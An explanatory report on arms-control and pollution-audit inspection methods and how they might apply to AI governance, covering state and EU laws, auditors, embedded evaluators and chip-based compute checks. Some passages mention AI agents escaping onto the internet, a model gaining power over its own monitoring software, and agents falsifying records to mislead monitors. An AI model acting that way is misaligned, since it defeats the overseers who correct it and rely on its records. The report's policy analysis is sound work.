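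In 1997 the agency's members responded with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and research on nuclear fuel that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They can also visit other places to settle a question about the state's declarations. Wherever they go, they can wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which are very hard to remove completely.

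Inspectors had already learned a lot from samples in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams of it. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like hidden waste stores. The agency asked to inspect the stores in February 1993. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had caught the lie 13 years before North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but no other government or institution managed to make it give up its programme.

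The Additional Protocol leaves large gaps. It is voluntary, and although about 140 states now apply it, some of the most worrying do not. Syria had not accepted the protocol when it built what the agency later judged was very likely a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. Work on the other parts of a bomb, such as its conventional explosives, may involve no nuclear material, and inspectors have little right to search for such work.

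Inspectors also need to know where to look, because an enrichment plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building. An exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002. Tips like this help the agency find hidden sites, much as tips from employees help investigators find fraud. The people who provide them have their own aims, so inspectors still have to check the sites themselves.

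### Two treaties, one with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors confirm that the weapons are destroyed and visit civilian chemical plants that could make more. By July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemicals.

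The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Members are supposed to exchange information every year, but only about half do. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. Diplomats spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

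The first half of that argument has some force, because biological weapons are much harder to verify than chemical ones. A few cells can grow into a large stock within days, and a laboratory can destroy it quickly. The equipment used to produce them can also make vaccines. But verification is not hopeless. In 1995 UN inspectors cornered Iraq over its biological programme partly with suppliers' records, which showed that it had imported many tonnes more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use.

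Inspections can fail to prevent a chemical attack, as they did in Syria. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By mid-2014 ships had taken all of the declared chemicals out of the country. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. They could compare the sarin with chemicals from Syria's old stockpile, and concluded that it had most likely been made with an ingredient from that stockpile.

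Without the earlier inspections, the investigators would have had much less to compare their evidence with. But Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of their mandate that autumn, and the treaty's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that Syria had more than 100 sites linked to chemical weapons, several times the number it had declared.

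Counting known violations can't show whether the chemical or the biological weapons treaty works better. Inspectors find violations that would otherwise stay hidden, so a treaty with inspectors can look worse than one without. Better evidence for the chemical treaty is that governments destroyed thousands of tonnes of declared weapons while outsiders watched. No outsider can confirm anything comparable for biological weapons.

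### Features of the checks that worked

Only the Gujarat study was an experiment, and it tested several measures together. Still, the checks that uncovered something tend to share certain features, and each of these features plausibly helps.

The party under inspection should not be able to choose, pay or dismiss the checker. International inspectors only partly meet this condition. The IAEA pays its inspectors from its members' contributions, but a state can refuse individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the more experienced ones.

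Surprise matters because a cheat who knows the inspection date can behave well that day. Suppose that a factory breaks the rules on 30 days a year and an inspector visits on 12. If the factory knows the dates in advance, the inspector sees no violations. If the inspector picks the days at random, the chance of catching at least one violation is about 65 per cent. Under the new rules in Gujarat, auditors still arranged their visits in advance, but the colleges came unannounced to repeat some of the readings, and the auditors could not predict which. If each false report had an independent 20 per cent chance of a repeat measurement, an auditor who filed ten false reports would have an 89 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked.

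Comparing several sources also helps, because a liar has to keep them all consistent. North Korea could falsify its records, but it could not make the particles in its laboratories match them. Sources that depend on one another add much less. If an auditor copies figures from the plant's own logbook, the copy gives the regulator no further evidence that the figures are correct.

Finally, discovery must lead to something that the cheat wants to avoid. Gujarat's regulator threatened to close plants, or cut off their power, in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. When the audits became honest, it was the dirtiest plants that cut their pollution. Plants slightly over the limit hardly changed, and the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage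 points, which could easily be chance. More truthful reports seem to have reduced pollution only where the owners expected to be punished for it.

### What checking costs

The new audits in Gujarat were fairly cheap. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including what the plants spent on reducing pollution, and brought benefits worth about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. Inspecting more often was poorer value. According to a summary of the research grant on Grantome, extra inspections improved compliance only modestly, because the regulator had to visit and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up.

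Inspections also expose secrets that have nothing to do with cheating. A drug company may fear that an inspector will learn its production methods, and an army may fear exposing far more damaging secrets. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Those reports gave every state with secrets to protect a reason to suspect inspectors of spying.

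Negotiators have found partial solutions. Under both the Additional Protocol and the chemical treaty, a state can cover sensitive equipment or limit what inspectors see in a room, as long as it helps them answer their question another way. Confidentiality rules can also reassure companies, but they keep information from the public. India's new rules make it professional misconduct for an environmental auditor to disclose a company's confidential information without authorisation, so residents near a factory may still not learn what the auditor found.

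A clean report can create false confidence. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The OPCW's statement was accurate because it covered only declared weapons, but a careless reader could have taken it to mean that Russia had none left. In 2011, Libya's new government found hidden chemical shells, years after the old government had declared its stocks.

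Checkers can also come to serve the people they check, even under good rules. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. A regulator could make collusion harder by rotating the colleges, or by sometimes sending two of them to measure the same plant without telling either about the other. That would make each check more expensive, and it would still depend on a regulator that wants accurate results.

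## How could AI rules be built so that they do not depend on trusting the developer?

In August 2023 three American advocacy groups published a plan, *Zero Trust AI Governance*. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) trace the name to computer security, where a "zero trust" network keeps checking every user instead of assuming that some are safe. Under the plan, AI developers would have to show that they comply with the rules at every stage of development, and outside auditors would have full access to their models' interfaces and data.

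The plan focuses on companies, but the same logic applies to anyone who holds a dangerous model. Rules that do not depend on trusting the developer attach duties to what a model can do and how people use it. The developer, its customers and the state all have the same duties, and an independent party checks their claims. The rule against carrying explosives and detonators in the same truck already works this way, because it applies to every driver.

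Such a rule can still end up relying on trust by accident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it leaves out incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of that kind, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. Its drafters seem to have assumed that a developer's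 own tests are safe.

### Regulating the company as well as the model

Many AI bills cover developers based on how much computation they use in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a threshold of 10^26 training operations is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it uses more computing power to produce them, and o1-mini, a far smaller version. O1-mini could outperform many leading models at writing code, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Training computation is also hard to define. A developer may use one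 model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed training run, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to count that computation.

Lawmakers could instead make the duties begin when a model shows a dangerous ability. But developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, because finding one would bring new duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as an organisation. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Regulators could then examine risks that rules about models do not cover. For example, a company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also quietly abolish an internal committee meant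 to prevent such failures.

The safety of a widely used AI system depends on what the company keeps doing, which makes AI companies more like banks than drug makers. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, but a medicine that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does.

This approach singles out certain organisations, as sorting actors does, but it gives companies above the spending threshold more scrutiny instead of the extra discretion that a trusted developer gets. Governments watch the largest banks most closely because the failure of one would hurt everybody else, even if nobody suspects it of dishonesty.

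A spending threshold also has gaps. Suppose one company spends $2 billion developing a dangerous model and a rival copies the method for $50 million. The second model is just as dangerous, but its developer may be far below the threshold. The rule would also miss a customer that uses the model without developing anything. These cases show why rules about models and uses still have a role, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept. Besides organisation-wide duties for the largest developers, there need to be duties for everyone who holds a dangerous model, however little they spent developing it.

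Regulating companies can also turn back into trusting them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal under which an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a ten-year charter from Congress to operate. Officials might come to treat a company with a charter as safe for the whole ten years. To prevent this, the proposal would require high-risk systems to be tested in isolated government facilities and executives to sign safety certifications every quarter, under penalty of perjury. The penalty would discourage executives from lying, but it would do less about bad news that never reaches them, which was the problem Sagan found in the American nuclear forces.

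### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. Providers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply, but it binds only those that sign it.

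The newest instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed in September 2026. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | White House Accord |
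|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must report | Safety plan to the public; risk summaries and serious incidents to the state | Much the same | Safety plan, model reports and serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Findings to a committee of its own board |
| Who checks | State officials; no compulsory outside audit | State officials; no compulsory outside audit | The AI Office and, in many cases, outside evaluators | An outside auditor or evaluator |
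| Who chooses and pays the outside checker | Nobody has to | Nobody has to | Usually the company, though the AI Office can appoint its own experts | The company |
| Protection for employees | Covers staff who work on serious risks; large developers need an anonymous channel | Left to general labour law | EU whistleblower law | None in its four layers of oversight |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

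Delaney and colleagues point out that California and New York require developers to describe how they manage risks and then follow that plan, but set no minimum standard for it. A company with an undemanding plan can therefore comply more easily than one with a strict plan. California does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so some concealment is an offence even before anyone gets hurt.

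European fines can be much larger than California's. California's heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. A company with worldwide sales of €20 billion could face a European fine of €600 million.

The Accord comes closest to requiring an audit of every signatory. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, has an internal team test that monitoring, and brings in an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of its board then makes sure the problems get fixed. The government does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

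CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported the first deadlines, which the White House announced on 3 December. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will write the standards they are audited against, and the auditors may start work before those standards are ready.

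Congress may replace some of the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would override only weaker state laws. The outline would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report summarised in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

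Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It cleared a committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported.

### Reports on models used inside the company

Rules that take effect when a company releases a model don't cover the earlier period when only its staff can use it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the government asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026)). Government testers can then see what a model does without relying on the developer's description. But the developer may have been using the model for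 some time before that month begins.

Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover two dangers, that the model misbehaves on its own or that an employee misuses it. For each, the developer would give evidence about means, motive and opportunity, much as a detective might. The evidence about a model would include:

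- what it can do, including how much it contributes to the company's own research
- how it behaved in tests that gave it a tempting chance to break the rules
- which systems it can reach, and who or what monitors it there

The developer would report how it vets employees, how often they have broken security rules, and how many have each level of access. It would give this part to regulators in confidence, because it could help a malicious employee find weak points. Reporting on employees matters partly because they sometimes use versions of a model without the usual safety filters.

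California already requires summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and New York will too once the RAISE Act takes effect. A quarterly report can easily miss a short internal phase, such as the six weeks or more that Claude Mythos Preview spent inside Anthropic. If reports are due every 90 days and a 42-day phase begins at a random point between them, there is a 53 per cent chance that it will end before the next report. Requiring a report when a new model arrives avoids this.

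By comparing successive reports, a regulator could notice, for example, that a model has gained permission to change the software that monitors it, or that the number of people with access to an unfiltered version has doubled. It could also compare companies. It could not learn about misbehaviour the developer has missed, or detect a number the developer has made up.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

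To catch a false report from a developer, someone else has to see the records behind it. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose that outsiders with secure access to non-public information verify developers' safety and security claims. They describe four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited assessment to continuous checking that would still work if the company were trying to deceive the auditor.

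An audit of this kind could compare a company's public account of an incident with its internal messages to establish when staff first knew about it. METR's investigators could not do this for the Hugging Face attack, because their job was to study the agents. An auditor could also check whether a company follows its own safety plan. But auditors see only samples, and even a good auditor can miss a conversation that left no record. A company can also fix or hide problems before a short audit.

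Embedded evaluators would work inside the company all the time. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI developers admit them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator might notice a risky test while it was running, or a rule that staff routinely ignore. In May, weeks before the attack, OpenAI employees saw agents reaching the internet, and someone whose only job was safety might have taken that more seriously.

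Even if a company promises to admit these evaluators, how much they could find depends on the terms of their access. They are not independent if the company chooses them, limits what they may read, approves what they publish and can remove them. The American nuclear regulator offers a stronger model. It stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the plant's owner does not hire them and cannot dismiss them. The regulator moves them on after some years so that they do not grow too close to the staff.

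Even with those powers, a few evaluators could not watch thousands of employees and far more AI agents. The evaluators would need automated tools to search the records, and an agent that can falsify its records might mislead those tools. They would also learn little about copies of the model that a customer or ministry runs elsewhere.

### Checking agreements through computer chips

If governments agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, each would want to check that the others were complying, but none would want foreign inspectors reading its models. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to check compliance without giving inspectors that access. It relies on the fact that training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips.

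In his scheme, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training, a short code that nobody can use to reconstruct the model. Inspectors read the stored codes from a random sample of chips. The developer must then produce a training record that matches these codes, and the inspectors check it by repeating parts of the training run.

The sample can be surprisingly small. If a secret run uses a share f of a country's declared chips, and inspectors examine n chips at random, then:

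chance of finding at least one chip from the secret run = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly trains a model on 10,000 of them. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used. If a better method lets the country train the same model with 1,000 chips, that chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors would have to examine ten times as many chips to bring it back to 95 per cent.

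The sample is useless if the country hides the chips themselves. Inspectors would need to track chips from the factory, which is plausible because few companies make the most advanced ones. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia, the largest supplier, has announced that it will make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are. But inspectors need to know more than location. The US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, yet Chinese developers could still rent time on such chips in data centres abroad until an American rule addressed this in November 2026. A location check would not have detected these rentals, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

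Hardware checks could reveal large, undeclared training runs on known chips. They would reveal much less about small runs or about how people use a model after training. A stolen model, for example, takes far fewer chips to run than to train. No arms control treaty yet relies on such checks, and they would work only if the governments that agreed to them then let inspectors in.

### Military and classified use

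The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also excludes national defence. California's SB 53 covers developers that sell to the military, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. A developer may therefore have to explain how its model could help a criminal attack a power grid, but it does not have to explain how the government could cause a catastrophe by using the model lawfully.

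There are practical reasons for these exemptions. A state legislature has little power over the armed forces, and a public report on a classified system could tell an enemy how to defeat it. But the exemptions also put the fewest outside checks on the most powerful uses, and governments have hidden dangerous programmes from their own citizens before.

Some partial checks exist. Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon would be lawful. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In both cases, the organisation that wants the weapon also reviews it, so these checks are better at catching mistakes than misconduct.

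Inspectors general are more independent. The US Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress as well as to the department, and can examine classified records. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed that inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the notice the law requires. An inspector general whom the president can remove so easily has a reason to be careful about what to investigate.

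Congressional committees can question officials in secret and withhold money, but they can't ask about a programme they have never heard of, and few of their members have the time or technical knowledge to examine a model. Suppliers sometimes know more, but Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk after it insisted on two limits.

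Legislators could require a ministry to test its models, keep records and report incidents just as a company does, but to different inspectors. These inspectors would have security clearance and answer to parliament, and ministers could not dismiss them. They could publish the number of serious incidents without describing them. Delaney and colleagues' confidential section for regulators applies the same idea on a smaller scale.

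This would help citizens more than it would help other countries, since a foreign government has little reason to believe another state's inspectors. It would also fail if officials hid a programme from the inspectors, as Swiss intelligence officers hid their knowledge of Crypto AG from ministers. The inspectors would need sources of information that the ministry does not control, such as the supplier's delivery records and the electricity use of its data centres, and staff would need a safe way to report to them.

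### Cost, secrecy and delay

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It covers all state AI laws, including those that affect ordinary businesses, so it is a poor guide to the cost of auditing a few large developers. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, a $5 million audit would add only 0.5 per cent to that spending.

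Small companies have a stronger complaint. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, argued that inconsistent state rules burden them most and may drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A spending threshold exempts most small companies from the company-wide duties. It can't excuse one that holds a model capable of mass harm, though regulators could share the cost of checking the model.

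Auditors also create a risk to secrets, because each person who can read a company's training methods is one more person a spy can bribe. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and taking no copies, but they can't remove it. The remaining risk seems worth accepting for the most dangerous models, but it would be harder to justify for ordinary products, where there is less harm to prevent.

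If a month of government testing delayed defenders' access, it would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of the six-to-twelve-month head start that Anthropic predicted. Testers can avoid much of this delay by working while the developer is still using the model internally. Regulators can also let defenders start at once and inspect their records later, unless the first misuse would itself be a catastrophe, in which case the check has to come before access.

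### Who audits the auditors?

The most serious objection is that the auditors may be unreliable. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assessments, complains in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the White House Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow assessment, and publish a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Two developers could both honour the Accord with assessments of very different quality.

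Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their conflicts of interest and independent reviews of their work. Her firm would probably gain from such rules, but that doesn't make her wrong. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another auditor, adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Such undercutting seems to have happened in Gujarat, where honest measurements cost more than the typical audit fee.

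Gujarat's experiment also suggests a step beyond disclosure. A regulator could similarly assign AI auditors at random, pay them from a fee collected from every developer, and recheck their work. Random assignment requires several competent firms, and AI auditing may not have them yet. Until it does, the regulator could at least choose the auditor itself and publish its reasons.

Some legislators have tried to regulate the auditors. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, was drafted to make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and to let the public report their misconduct. The original version of SB 813, another 2025 bill, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. This approach was riskier because it would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and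 it might have made it harder for injured people to prove that the certifier was wrong.

### One model in three places

Suppose an AI model can find flaws in power-grid software and write programs that exploit them. Its developer uses it for research, an approved customer uses it to test electricity companies' defences with their permission, and a defence ministry has a copy on a classified network. Under rules that don't depend on trust, all three would face much the same checks.

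| Check | Company | Approved customer | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an attack on a live system | Two people approve it, and the system's owner consents | The same | Two people approve it, and an official outside the unit confirms the legal authority |
| Records of use | An outside body keeps a copy | The developer keeps a copy | Cleared inspectors keep a copy |
| Surprise inspections | Auditors whom the regulator assigns | The regulator's staff | Cleared inspectors who answer to parliament |
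| After an accident | Tell the regulator and the victim within a day | The same | Tell the inspectors within a day; they decide when to warn the victim |
| Staff who see a danger | Legal protection and a direct line to the regulator | The same | Legal protection and a direct line to the inspectors |
| Penalty for hiding an accident | A fine linked to sales, and limits on using the model | A fine and loss of access | Parliament stops the programme, and officials may face prosecution |

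The ministry's column differs mainly because the ministry may want to carry out a lawful attack on an enemy's grid, so the rule can't require the owner's consent. Instead, someone with the power to refuse must approve each target. The company and the customer can't give themselves that authority, however responsible they are.

Suppose the model breaks into a hospital's network by mistake while working on an authorised task. Each holder has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the break-in and reporting it, and an independent check of the records has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. The hospital's regulator or the inspectors then have an 80 per cent chance of hearing about it, compared with 60 per cent without the check, so the check may not look very valuable.

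If the holder decides to hide the break-in, the first figure falls to 50 per cent and the second to zero. Current laws would leave the ministry closest to zero, because they exempt much of its work. If the hospital is in another country, the inspectors might have to choose between warning it and protecting a secret operation. A rule could require an anonymous warning whenever patients are in danger, but the ministry would probably argue that even this could reveal the operation.
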